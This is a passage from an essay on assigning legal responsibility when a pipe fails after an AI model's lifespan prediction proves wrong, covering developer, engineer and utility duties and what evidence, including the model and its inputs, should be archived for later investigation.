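The developer should answer for what it told the supplier about the model, such as which materials it had learned from and how it performed on unfamiliar ones. If the developer knew of a fault and kept quiet, or advertised the model for predicting pipe life without evidence, it should share the cost. If the supplier used a general-purpose model without the developer's knowledge, the developer has a much weaker connection to the failure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models who sign the EU's code of practice already have to say who inside the company is responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility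 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code deals with systemic risks, not faulty pipe estimates, but naming a responsible post would be useful here too, provided the duty passes to whoever holds the post next.

The engineer should be responsible for checking the prediction competently. She should ask whether the tests could have produced the failure mechanism expected in use, and record any doubts. If she does this and the pipe still fails in a way nobody foresaw, she has met that responsibility. Professional insurance usually covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so a retired engineer may have no cover unless somebody keeps paying for it.

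The utility controls the installation and sees the first failures, so it should be responsible for laying the pipe on unstable ground, ignoring early leaks, and keeping records too vague to reveal them.

Re-running the original model can help separate these errors, as Howerton and Lessler recommend for scenario projections. Suppose the model predicted that a pipe would last 50 years on stable ground, and it failed after 20. If the same model gives 35 years when re-run with the ground settlement that actually occurred, the unexpected settlement accounts for 15 of the 30 missing years and the model's own error for the other 15. A court would still have to decide how to divide the money, but it would have a much better starting point than the four parties' accusations against each other.

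Under the directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The companies settle their shares afterwards, so the injured person should not have to wait for them to agree.

### What to keep for a later investigation

That calculation is possible only if somebody has kept the exact version of the model, along with its settings and the software needed to run it. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storage costs very little. Running it in 2056 may be harder, because the hardware will have changed. The archive should also contain the original output and the model's answers to a set of test questions, so that investigators can check whether the restored model behaves as it originally did. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot copy it, so their contract should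 require the developer to deposit it with an independent archive.

Investigators need the inputs as much as the model, including the test data, any results that the supplier left out, and the assumptions about pressure, temperature and soil. They also need the instructions given to the AI system and the number of products it compared. Storing a few metres of unused pipe in the dark would let them run tests that do not exist yet.

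The same archive should include the stated uncertainty as the buyer received it. If the model gave a range of 15 to 80 years but the sales brochure stated "50 years", a failure in year 20 is strong evidence against the brochure but little evidence against the model.

Evidence of known objections is easily lost, and after a failure people tend to think it was obvious beforehand. A dated list of who objected, why, and how the supplier replied would show what was known at the time. It could protect an honest supplier that relies on the development risk defence, and it could also expose a supplier that hid what it knew.

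Companies may prefer not to write such a list, because a court can order them to disclose it. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries even messages from a company's in-house lawyers are not protected from disclosure. A law that only punishes companies for withholding records therefore gives them a reason to keep fewer. A better law would require the archive as a condition of sale and let courts presume a defect if it is missing when the pipe breaks.
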